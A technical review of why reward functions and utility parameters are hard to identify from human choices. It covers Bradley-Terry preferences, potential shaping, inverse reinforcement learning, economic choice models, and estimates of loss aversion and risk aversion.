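The results below are from Skalse and colleagues and apply to one fixed environment. "Noisy" means that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to returns, with a sensitivity the analyst knows. "Shaping" means shaping with a potential that has the same value at every starting state.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of steps that cannot happen |
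| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping, and the rewards of steps the chooser can never reach |
| Choices between lotteries over full trajectories | Shaping, the unit of reward, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The unit of reward and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything about single-step rewards except their order and which of them are positive, zero or negative |
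| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least everything that lotteries leave undetermined, and possibly more |

Skalse and colleagues show that an analyst who knows the exact return of every full trajectory, rather than just comparisons, still cannot rule out shaping as long as the potential is zero at the start. The return is a total, so it doesn't show how much each step contributed.

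Comparisons of fragments can reveal the difference between the two reward functions because a fragment can stop partway through a trajectory. The fragment from the start to s1 has a return of 0 under reward function 1 and 9 under reward function 2. A Bradley-Terry chooser comparing it with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, would pick it half the time under reward function 1 and 99.99% of the time under reward function 2. Even a noiseless chooser's choices would reveal the difference, because the two fragments tie under reward function 1, while the longer one always wins under reward function 2.

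Skalse and colleagues point out that this result depends on very flexible comparisons, including ones between a single step and nothing. It's unclear how a human rater would answer such a question. If raters see only clips with the same number of steps, adding 2 points to every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the comparisons can't reveal the change, even though we have just seen that it can reverse the robot's choice of route. The result also assumes a choice model in which the rater judges a clip only by the reward inside it and ignores how promising its final position is.

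### Why mistakes are informative

Under Bradley-Terry, a chooser who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the difference between the two returns. A noiseless chooser always picks a return of 9, whether the alternative is 8 or 0. A Bradley-Terry chooser picks 9 over 8 in 73.1% of cases and 9 over 0 in 99.99%, so an analyst can use the rate of mistakes to measure the difference.

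But part of this extra information comes from the analyst's assumptions. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories reveal the unit of reward only if the analyst already knows the sensitivity, because, as with the three answers, doubling every reward and halving the sensitivity leaves every probability the same. Without that knowledge, these comparisons leave the same ambiguity as comparisons of lotteries.

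The form of the noise matters even more. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely "very heavily" on it, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of gaps. Suppose the chooser picks the worse option by mistake 10% of the time, whatever the options are. The analyst then learns only the order, because the better option is chosen 90% of the time whether the gap is tiny or enormous. Or suppose the noise in each impression is spread evenly over a band one unit wide. The formula for general noise then gives a 73.1% preference at a gap of about 0.27, but a 100% preference at every gap of 1 or more. Gaps of 2 and 200 look the same in a direct comparison, though the analyst could still measure a large gap by adding up small ones if there were enough options in between. An analyst who does not know the form of the noise may have to do without the sizes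 of gaps. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes a training method for that case, which uses only the sign of the difference between two trajectories and does not try to recover numerical rewards.

The assumption of unlimited data is also unrealistic. Under Bradley-Terry, an option with a lead of 9 loses about 12 times in 100,000 comparisons, and one with a lead of 10 loses about 5 times. Telling those leads apart directly would take a great many repetitions of the same comparison, but *ResponseRank* points out that large data sets for training chatbots typically contain each comparison only once. The MultiPref data set used in that paper has four judgments per comparison, so the share of judgments favoring an answer can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. In practice, most information about the size of a lead has to come from other comparisons, on the assumption that similar answers have similar rewards.

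Noiseless choices can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards too, because returns are sums. An environment might pay 10, 1 or 0 at every step and let the chooser take the steps in any order. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless stream of 1s has a return of 10, the same as an immediate 10 followed by 0s. A chooser who is indifferent between them reveals that one reward is ten times the other. If the larger reward were only 5, the chooser would prefer the stream. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves more generally that if two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a shift and a change of scale.

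Few real environments permit every conceivable trajectory. The same paper gives the example of a tree-shaped environment, where paths branch and never rejoin. Each complete path can then have any total reward, so a noiseless ranking determines only the order of the totals. A chatbot that writes an answer word by word has a tree-shaped environment if we treat the text so far as the state, because two different beginnings never lead to the same text. Noisy comparisons of complete answers could also determine the differences between their totals. But moving reward from one word of an answer to an earlier one is potential shaping, so no comparison of complete answers can show which word received the reward.

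### The same problem in economics

Economists encountered shaping while studying observed behaviour rather than stated comparisons. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly picks from a short list of actions, and each action affects the situations the person will face later. In John Rust's well-known application, someone decides whether to replace a bus engine or keep it running. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the discovery that such behaviour does not identify rewards to three works in economics (Hotz and Miller, 1993; Rust, 1994; Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) and one in machine learning (Ng and colleagues, 1999).

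If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale one, the log-odds of choosing action a over action b in state s equal Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), where Q is an action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. Suppose a manager replaces bus engines with a certain mileage in 20% of months. The log-odds of replacing are −1.39, so replacing an engine is worth 1.39 less than keeping it. But this figure combines the cost of the new engine with the benefit of driving a more reliable bus later, and the two amounts can't be separated using the choices alone.

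Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and set

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where π(a|s) is the observed probability of the action and E is the average over the states that may follow. This reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and v(s) turns out to be the value of being in state s. The formula is potential shaping with −v as the potential. With 100 bands of mileage and two actions, there are 200 rewards to find and only 100 independent probabilities to find them from, which leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state.

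Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest solution, in which the reward of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the manager takes it. For the engine above, that is −1.61 for replacing and −0.22 for keeping. Rawat and Rust use this "trivial estimator" to show that a perfect fit proves little. It describes a manager who places no value on future states and considers only the current month, but a manager who worries a great deal about breakdowns next year could behave identically.

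Magnac and Thesmar showed that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in this setting, according to Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026). Economists usually remove it by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In the bus example, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model's specification. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, because for any pattern of behaviour the model allows, some reward function with that anchor reproduces it. Rawat and Rust say the assumption about the anchor's reward is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the fit is perfect, and predictions for changed conditions may be wrong too.

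Both statements are correct, but Rawat and Rust's matters more to anyone who wants to interpret the rewards. Setting C's utility to zero assumes nothing about preferences, because only differences between utilities have meaning, whereas fixing the cost of replacement in all 100 mileage bands makes 100 assumptions about the manager. If replacing an old engine is more trouble than replacing a newer one, the analyst will wrongly attribute the difference to the costs of running the bus.

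Here, too, a perfect chooser reveals less than a noisy one. Cao and colleagues note that if someone always takes the best action, a constant reward function fits the behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Comparisons of trajectories can also distinguish some reward functions that observed behaviour cannot. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same effect on the decision as 5 for both. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that raters who see which state occurred could tell these apart. The economic models avoid this ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action.

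### Reward models with a variance for each answer

A further ambiguity arises when developers try to represent disagreement among raters. Suppose half of the raters prefer one answer and half prefer the other. Bradley-Terry gives both answers the same reward, whether the raters were indifferent or sharply divided. Some developers therefore train models that give each answer two numbers, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. If the rewards follow normal distributions, the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

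Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution and not for a potential. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone do not identify these models. Adding a constant to every mean changes no probability, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. The size of a standard deviation therefore has no meaning by itself. Bradley-Terry avoids the problem of scale only because it fixes the noise in advance.

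When each question has few answers, the ambiguity goes beyond shift and scale. The formula contains only the sum of the two variances, so standard deviations of 1 and 1 have the same effect as 1.4 and 0.2. If the data contain only one pair of answers to a question, it is impossible to tell which answer divided the raters, one of the things the developer might have learned from the extra number.

Three answers are not enough either, because they give only three pairwise probabilities and the model still has four free numbers after the analyst fixes a zero and a unit. In the original example, the probabilities were 0.731 for A over B, 0.731 for B over C and 0.881 for A over C. Means of 1.67, 0.83 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, 0.91 and 1 reproduce them to within rounding. So do means of 1.32, 0.55 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, 0.74 and 0.5. In the first solution, the steps from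 C to B and from B to A are about equal. In the second, the step from B to A is about 40% larger than the step from C to B, and raters disagree twice as much about A as about C. The means are in the same order in every solution, because a probability above one half always gives the preferred answer the higher mean. A neural network that scores many answers to many questions is more constrained, but only because of the assumption that similar answers have similar means and variances.

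The models so far assume that the noise in one option is independent of the noise in another. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* and let normally distributed impressions of different options be correlated, as when people who like one spicy dish tend to like another. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations give the same pairwise probabilities, even after the analyst has fixed the zero and the unit.

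In the red bus/blue bus problem, a classic puzzle about choice, passengers split evenly between a blue bus and a red one, and evenly between red buses from two different companies. Suppose all three buses are available. If passengers' impressions of them are independent and equally variable, each bus gets a third of the passengers. If passengers hardly distinguish between the two red buses, the blue bus gets about half and each red bus about a quarter. Every pairwise comparison is split 50-50 in both cases, so pooled data from any number of such comparisons cannot show how many passengers the blue bus would lose to a second red one.

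## What if we do not know how the choices were made?

What we infer about someone's values depends heavily on the choice model we assume. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. An analyst who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. An analyst who assumes that people overvalue short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that acted on this second conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

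Because of potential shaping, many reward functions fit the data even when the analyst knows the choice model. When the analyst has to infer both the choice model and the reward function from the same behaviour, far more combinations fit, and they can imply completely different things about what the chooser wants.

### Any values can fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases, so it serves as a choice model for whole courses of behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy, a complete list of what the person would do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so watching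 the person for longer would add no information.

If we do not know how the choices were made, every reward function fits every policy. To prove this, we can pair any reward function with a planner, the process that turns rewards into choices, that produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are. Someone who eats salad every day might value only cake, if their planner ignores rewards and always orders salad. Whatever an assistant does to help, there is some reward function the observer cannot rule out under which the resulting loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

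A planner that ignores rewards looks like an illegitimate explanation, and the usual response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. All the planner-reward pairs in the table fit the same policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What the person values |
|---|---|---|
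| Follows the policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for any other | Doing exactly what the person does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for any other | Doing anything else |
| A reasonable account of human planning and its biases | A reasonable account of human values | What we would normally say |
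| The same planner, applied to the negative of whatever rewards it receives | The negative of those values | The opposite of what we would normally say |

The pairs in the top three rows are about as short as a fitting pair can be. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so adding a few symbols to a program for any fitting pair turns it into a program for the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, and the top three are only a few symbols longer than that program. The pair in the bottom row is the reasonable pair with two minus signs added, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's values from their opposite.

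Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair takes much longer to describe than the policy. They argue that it has to include facts about bias, such as how far irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay, and why they distort it more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people differed over which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

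The conjecture is open to doubt. Even a very complicated pair can be the shortest way to produce its behaviour. If behaviour really comes from something like values combined with something like planning, the shortest program for the policy may compute it from those two parts. Programs for the top three pairs would then contain the reasonable pair plus a little more, so a search for the shortest pair would find the reasonable one first. Physics has similar degenerate theories, since anyone can write the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the initial conditions blank, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless to physicists.

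This reply works less well against the negated pair. A physicist can add two minus signs that cancel, and it doesn't matter because the predictions stay the same. But an assistant that tries to satisfy −R instead of R does the worst possible thing, even though both versions predict the person's behaviour equally well. The reply also assumes that the brain divides into values and planning roughly as we imagine, which it may not.

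A remark such as "I should have gone to the gym" is evidence that an evening of television was a lapse only if the analyst assumes that people usually know their own values and report them honestly. Speaking is also behaviour, and the planner that produces π whatever the rewards are also produces the remark. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They note that people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

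### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested how weak the assumptions can be. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because a planner that maximises R in every task makes the same choices as one that minimises −R. They then added either tasks whose rewards the analyst already knows or the assumption that the person is close to optimal.

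The researchers simulated people moving around small mazes, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and each type had a noisy version. A neural network inferred the rewards, and the researchers calculated how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

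| What the analyst assumes or learns | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes that the person is optimal apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

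For simulated people who planned perfectly, the program in the bottom row predicted 72.4% of their moves after the researchers rearranged the walls, compared with 63.6% for the program that started from an optimal planner. But the rewards it learned earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the other program. Breiman chose between models by their accuracy on new data, which here would have meant choosing the model whose learned rewards were nearly useless.

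Learning the planner introduced error, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated people were optimal, an exact model of an optimal planner recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, about ten points more than the learned planners. When the simulated people were noisy, the exact model's result fell to 8.7%. Shah and colleagues favour a compromise that uses what psychologists know about biases and learns the rest, though they had no data from real people.

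A bias can even help an analyst who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a dangerous hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards is larger, so an analyst learns nothing about the rewards from the move. If the person is an optimist, the analyst can infer which reward is larger, because an optimist takes the risk and heads for it.

### Defaults that reverse a ranking

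Comparisons between answers have the same problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* splits the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j into two parts:

log-odds = default + attention × (v(i) − v(j))

Here v is the value the chooser would give each answer after careful thought. The attention multiplier, which is zero or more, measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. The default is the influence of a habit, such as a liking for familiar formats.

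For any candidate values and any levels of attention, an analyst can subtract attention × (v(i) − v(j)) from the observed log-odds and call the remainder the default. The model then reproduces every choice probability exactly. Suppose the chooser's true values in the running example reverse the fitted ranking, with 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and attention is 1 throughout.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Part due to value | Default required | Chance of the same choice from the default alone |
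|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| B over C | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| A over C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.982 |

These defaults are consistent with each other, since a format worth 4 points to A, 2 to B and 0 to C would produce all three. If attention is only 0.1, much weaker defaults of 1.1, 1.1 and 2.2 are enough. On their own, these would give probabilities of 0.750, 0.750 and 0.900. So when raters barely read the answers, a habit slightly stronger than the observed preference can hide values opposite to those their choices suggest.

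If the analyst can rule out defaults altogether, the choices determine the order of the values but not the gaps between them. Values of 100, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the choices if attention is about 0.01 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 0.02 for A against C. An even split of votes may therefore mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that one contains a serious error that most raters miss. Bradley-Terry treats both cases as a small difference in utility.

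### Reward so far or regret

Most researchers assume that people who compare clips of behaviour judge partial return, the total reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead, which is how far the clip falls short of the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

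regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could collect from that position onwards. Suppose that a delivery van loses $1 for every square it crosses. One clip shows it driving two squares straight towards its destination, and another shows it driving two squares directly away. Both have a partial return of −2, but the regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the other, because the van wastes two moves and needs two more to get back.

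Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of every clip of a given length identify the best behaviour, with or without noise. Clips made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, so no other clip beats them more than half the time, and the analyst can use this to find the best actions. Comparisons by partial return don't guarantee this. For example, suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. Someone who chooses by partial return without noise ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, although the risk is worth taking only at 11. Someone who chooses by regret prefers the risky action at 11, even in clips where it loses, and the safe action at 9. The theorem covers only which actions are best, not the exact rewards, and it applies only to people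 who choose by regret.

To find out whether they do, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten map. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The subjects practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing those who had misunderstood the game or preferred to hit the sheep, the researchers were left with 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

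The error, again the average of −log(p), was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people made. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. For a given difference in partial return, people also tended to favour clips that improved the van's position.

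The choice of model mattered less for driving the van. With about 180 or more preferences, reward functions learned under either model led to near-optimal routes, and the regret model's advantage was clearer with less data. Knox and colleagues had also added some pairs of clips specifically to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

The researchers could compare the models' errors because they had taught the subjects the rewards. Ordinarily an analyst has to estimate the rewards too, and can adjust those estimates under each model to fit the choices. Researchers can also change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained people to follow a particular choice model, or showed them the calculated regret or partial return while they compared clips. The distinction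 between regret and partial return matters less for most chatbots, whose raters compare complete answers as single steps.

### Different goals or different beliefs

Regret is also a weak model of choice because the chooser may be wrong about the best available behaviour. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. Clip A shows it taking one step to the left edge of a grid, and clip B shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, while someone with the same goal who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A. An analyst who knows that the grid does not wrap around, and assumes the chooser knows it too, will infer from a preference for A that the chooser values the left edge itself.

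The researchers' solution is to score a clip by its reward plus the chooser's own estimate, correct or not, of what will follow. They prove that if a reward function and a set of estimates together reproduce all of a person's comparisons, the reward function expresses that person's goals. The proof assumes that the person has such goals and judges every clip by one consistent picture of the future, in which the starting position has no lasting effect.

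The comparisons must also be varied enough. If every clip starts on the same square, away from the left edge, potential shaping can represent a belief about the edge as a desire to be there. If the analyst shapes the rewards with a potential of 10 at the edge and lowers the chooser's estimate for the edge by 10, every clip's score stays the same. Clips that start at the edge would distinguish the belief from the desire.

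### Pooled choices

So far the choices have come from one person or from people with similar aims. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study data that leave out something that affected the choices, which they call hidden context. It could be the rater's identity, mood or instructions. For example, one of Anthropic's data sets combines comparisons of how helpful answers are with comparisons of how harmless they are.

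If every pair of options is equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose half of the raters rank four answers A, B, D, C, and the other half rank them C, B, D, A. B always beats D and splits the vote evenly with A and C, so it wins 67% of its comparisons. A and C each win 50%, and D wins 33%. The fitted model gives B a utility about 0.53 higher than A's, although half of the raters prefer A to B and nobody ranks B first. Without D, the other three answers would have equal utilities.

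A Borda count also does not measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users get 1 point more from essay tips and 20% get 10 points more from the grant information, the grant information has the higher average utility, 2 points against 0.8. But essay tips win 80% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model scores them 1.39 higher.

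The same rule explains how uneven attention can reverse a fitted ranking. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but raters notice the gap between B and C much more easily than the other gaps. They prefer A to B and A to C about 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first.

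### Which assumptions can choices test?

A Bradley-Terry scale requires odds to multiply along any chain of comparisons, so choices that break this rule show that the scale does not fit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* applies this test to 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers. Departures from the rule made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win weakened the result to p = 0.06. Uneven attention could produce these departures, but so could pooling different users and questions. Passing the test proves little, because the reversed values with their matching defaults also pass it.

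An analyst who records which rater made each choice and what instructions they had can check whether either affects the choices. Showing raters the same answer in two formats would measure how much format influences them.

Small errors in the choice model are sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied when rewards inferred from behaviour using the wrong choice model still lead to the right decisions. Inference that assumed perfect choices was very fragile, while the noisy model behind Bradley-Terry tolerated moderate errors. But none of the standard models tolerated a wrong discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily, or a wrong account of how actions affect the environment.

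Some of the missing information has to come from outside the choices. Knox and colleagues used rewards they had set themselves, and response times are another source. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference in closeness (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is less clear that response times would help with chatbot answers, where a rater who misses a serious error may decide quickly.

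Even perfect measurements would not settle the normative assumptions. If raters choose well-formatted answers more often, an experiment can measure how much formatting affects their choices, but the analyst still has to decide whether good formatting distracts raters from an answer's value or is part of it.

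## How well do utility parameters estimated from human choices hold up?

Researchers have fitted utilities to people's choices between gambles for decades, and they often treat the results as lasting traits of those people. In *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022) point out that financial advisers and doctors need such measurements because clients and patients may not understand the risks of an investment or an operation well enough to choose for themselves.

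If a parameter describes a person, different sets of questions should give roughly the same estimate of it. Researchers can test an estimation method with parameter recovery: they simulate a chooser with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the known values. The results are a best case because the simulated chooser follows the fitted model exactly.

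### Loss aversion in coin tosses

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces probabilities with decision weights. It gives a gain of x dollars the value x^α and a loss of x dollars the value −λx^β, where λ, the loss-aversion parameter, describes how much more losses count than gains. If α and β are both 1 and λ is 2, losing $10 is as bad as winning $20 is good. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of λ in 1992 was 2.25.

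When α and β differ, λ depends on the unit of money. Suppose α is 0.8, β is 1, and λ is 2 when we count in dollars. If we count in cents, the same preferences give a λ of 0.80, so a person who seemed loss-averse now seems to weigh gains more heavily than losses.

Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, studied a popular way of measuring λ. The researcher offers a series of coin tosses, such as winning $20 on heads and losing $10 on tails, and the person accepts or rejects each one. Most studies use between 64 and 256 tosses. Walasek and Stewart set α and β to 1, partly because this task cannot separate curvature from loss aversion. Their model is then

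log-odds of accepting = bias + s × (gain − λ × loss)

The bias is a tendency to accept or refuse gambles regardless of the amounts. The multiplier s combines the person's sensitivity to differences in value with the decision weight for a 50% chance. Researchers often leave out the bias, but when Walasek and Stewart did so, the fit became significantly worse for 15% to 48% of participants in their earlier experiments.

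Imagine a chart with each toss's gain on the horizontal axis and its loss on the vertical axis. The tosses that a person is equally likely to accept or reject lie on a straight line:

loss = bias / (sλ) + gain / λ

The person mostly accepts tosses below the line. The line's slope depends only on λ, but its height also depends on the bias and s. If the line pivots around its middle, the person accepts more tosses at one end and fewer at the other, so the total number accepted hardly changes. The choices therefore determine the area below the line much better than they determine its slope.

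For example, suppose two choosers both have an s of 0.3. One has a λ of 2 and no bias. The other has a λ of 1.5 and a bias of −1.05, which represents a general reluctance to gamble.

| Toss | Chance of accepting: λ = 2, no bias | Chance of accepting: λ = 1.5, reluctant to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Win $20 or lose $4 | 97% | 96% |
| Win $20 or lose $10 | 50% | 61% |
| Win $12 or lose $6 | 50% | 46% |
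| Win $8 or lose $4 | 50% | 39% |
| Win $10 or lose $14 | 0.5% | 1.3% |

If both choosers were offered the 100 tosses whose gains and losses each run from $2 to $20 in steps of $2, the more loss-averse one would lean towards accepting 20 and be undecided about five, while the reluctant one would lean towards accepting 21. A chooser's 100 answers, one per toss, would together favour the correct description over the other by only about 3 to 1 on average.

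### How bad is the recovery?

Walasek and Stewart simulated people answering those 100 tosses, running 50 sessions for each of 6,586 parameter combinations. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. Estimates of λ and the bias tended to err in the same direction, but the estimated area below the line was almost always close to the truth.

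They then simulated 50 identical people with a λ of 1.26 and varied the number of answers each person gave. The middle half of the λ estimates spanned 0.21 with 64 answers per person, 0.15 with 128 and 0.07 with 640. The largest simulation had 3,840 answers per person, and the researchers concluded that even thousands of choices do not give a reliable estimate.

Their figures support a milder conclusion. The range shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, as ordinary sampling error does, and at that rate it would be below 0.03 with 3,840 answers. So λ is identified under this model, but few people will answer even 640 questions about coin tosses. The advantage of the area is also smaller here than it looks, because area and λ are on different scales. With 64 answers, the area's range was 0.04, or about 12% of its true value, compared with about 17% for λ.

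Errors of this size matter most when researchers compare individuals. A 2007 brain-imaging study reported a correlation of 0.85 between 16 people's estimated λ and the difference in their brains' responses to gains and losses. Walasek and Stewart simulated small studies in which the true correlation was 0.65. When they replaced each true λ with an estimate, the median correlation fell to 0.10, and the correlations in individual simulated studies ranged from −0.73 to 0.77. This may overstate the problem for the original study, whose participants each answered 256 questions, compared with 100 in the simulations.

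Group averages are much more precise than individual estimates because individual errors partly cancel. When the 50 identical people each gave 64 answers, one person's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the average of all 50 estimates had a standard error of only 0.02. But averaging does not remove an error that all the estimates share.

Walasek and Stewart advise researchers who use this task to simply count acceptances, which is equivalent to estimating the area when the tosses cover the range evenly. The count is easy to recover because it contains less information. A chooser with a λ of 2 and no bias accepts about a quarter of tosses when gains and losses both go up to $20, but about half when gains go up to $40. An acceptance rate describes a person's response to one set of tosses, so predicting their response to another set still requires a model.

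### Risk aversion and consistency

Loss aversion plays no part when gambles involve only gains, but risk aversion and consistency can still compensate for each other. Olschewski and colleagues studied a model in which a prize x has a utility of x^α, and the log-odds of choosing a gamble equal θ times the difference between its expected utility and the other gamble's. The chooser is risk-averse if α is below 1 and risk-seeking if α is above 1. A higher θ means more consistent choices. In experiments, people who face the same pair of gambles twice make the same choice only about 75–85% of the time.

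With suitable gambles, unlimited data identify both parameters. But for a particular set of gambles, very different parameters can predict nearly the same choices, which Olschewski and colleagues call empirical underidentification. They illustrate it with two choices from a set that researchers often use:

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Chance of choosing option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 37% chance of 18, otherwise 41 | 2% chance of 8, otherwise 56 | 74% |
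| 76% chance of 27, otherwise 47 | 12% chance of 29, otherwise 45 | 63% |

A risk-averse chooser with an α of 0.8 and a θ of 0.12 has these probabilities, and a risk-seeking chooser with an α of 1.2 and a θ of 0.0188 has the same ones to the nearest percentage point. Option 2 pays much more on average in both rows, 55 against 32 and 43 against 32, so both choosers prefer it. Their choices show only how consistently they choose it, and the analyst can match that consistency by adjusting θ.

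The estimates of α and θ are linked because a higher α makes all the utilities larger. Suppose a gamble pays 80 or 20 with equal probability. A risk-averse chooser values it at a guaranteed payment of about 48, and a risk-seeking chooser at about 52. If each is offered a choice between the gamble and a guaranteed payment 2 below that value, and θ is 1 for both, the risk-averse chooser takes the gamble 68% of the time and the risk-seeking chooser 99% of the time. The risk-seeking chooser's θ would have to be 0.15 for both to take it 68% of the time. Comparing θ between people with different attitudes to risk therefore doesn't show who is more consistent.

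### Better questions and better scales

Olschewski and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 60 choices each, using three sets of gambles. The first was random. The second, taken from earlier studies, left out pairs in which one gamble was better whatever the chooser's attitude to risk, as well as pairs with very unequal average payoffs. The third included only pairs in which the preferred gamble changes at some α between 0.2 and 2.8.

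| Set of gambles | Average error in α | Runs with an error in α above 0.2 | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 72% | 447% |
| From earlier studies | 21% | 42% | 168% |
| Preference changes with α | 12% | 17% | 76% |

An error above 0.2 can make a risk-averse chooser with an α of 0.8 look risk-seeking. In about 35% of runs with random gambles, the estimate wrongly made the chooser look risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

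Another remedy is to standardise the utilities so that their size depends less on α, for example by rescaling all the expected utilities to run from 0 to 1 or by converting each one into an equivalent sum of money. The researchers tried four such methods. All four nearly removed the correlation between the two estimates, and with the best set of gambles they cut the average error in θ from 76% to below 30%. With that set, however, none of them made α more accurate, and rescaling to run from 0 to 1 increased its error from 12% to 26%.

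Standardising utilities can also make the estimated parameters depend on which gambles people are shown. If the best and worst gambles in a set are assigned utilities of 1 and 0, adding a better gamble changes the scale for all the others. Olschewski and colleagues consider this acceptable within one kind of experiment but a problem when researchers compare people who saw different gambles or predict new choices.

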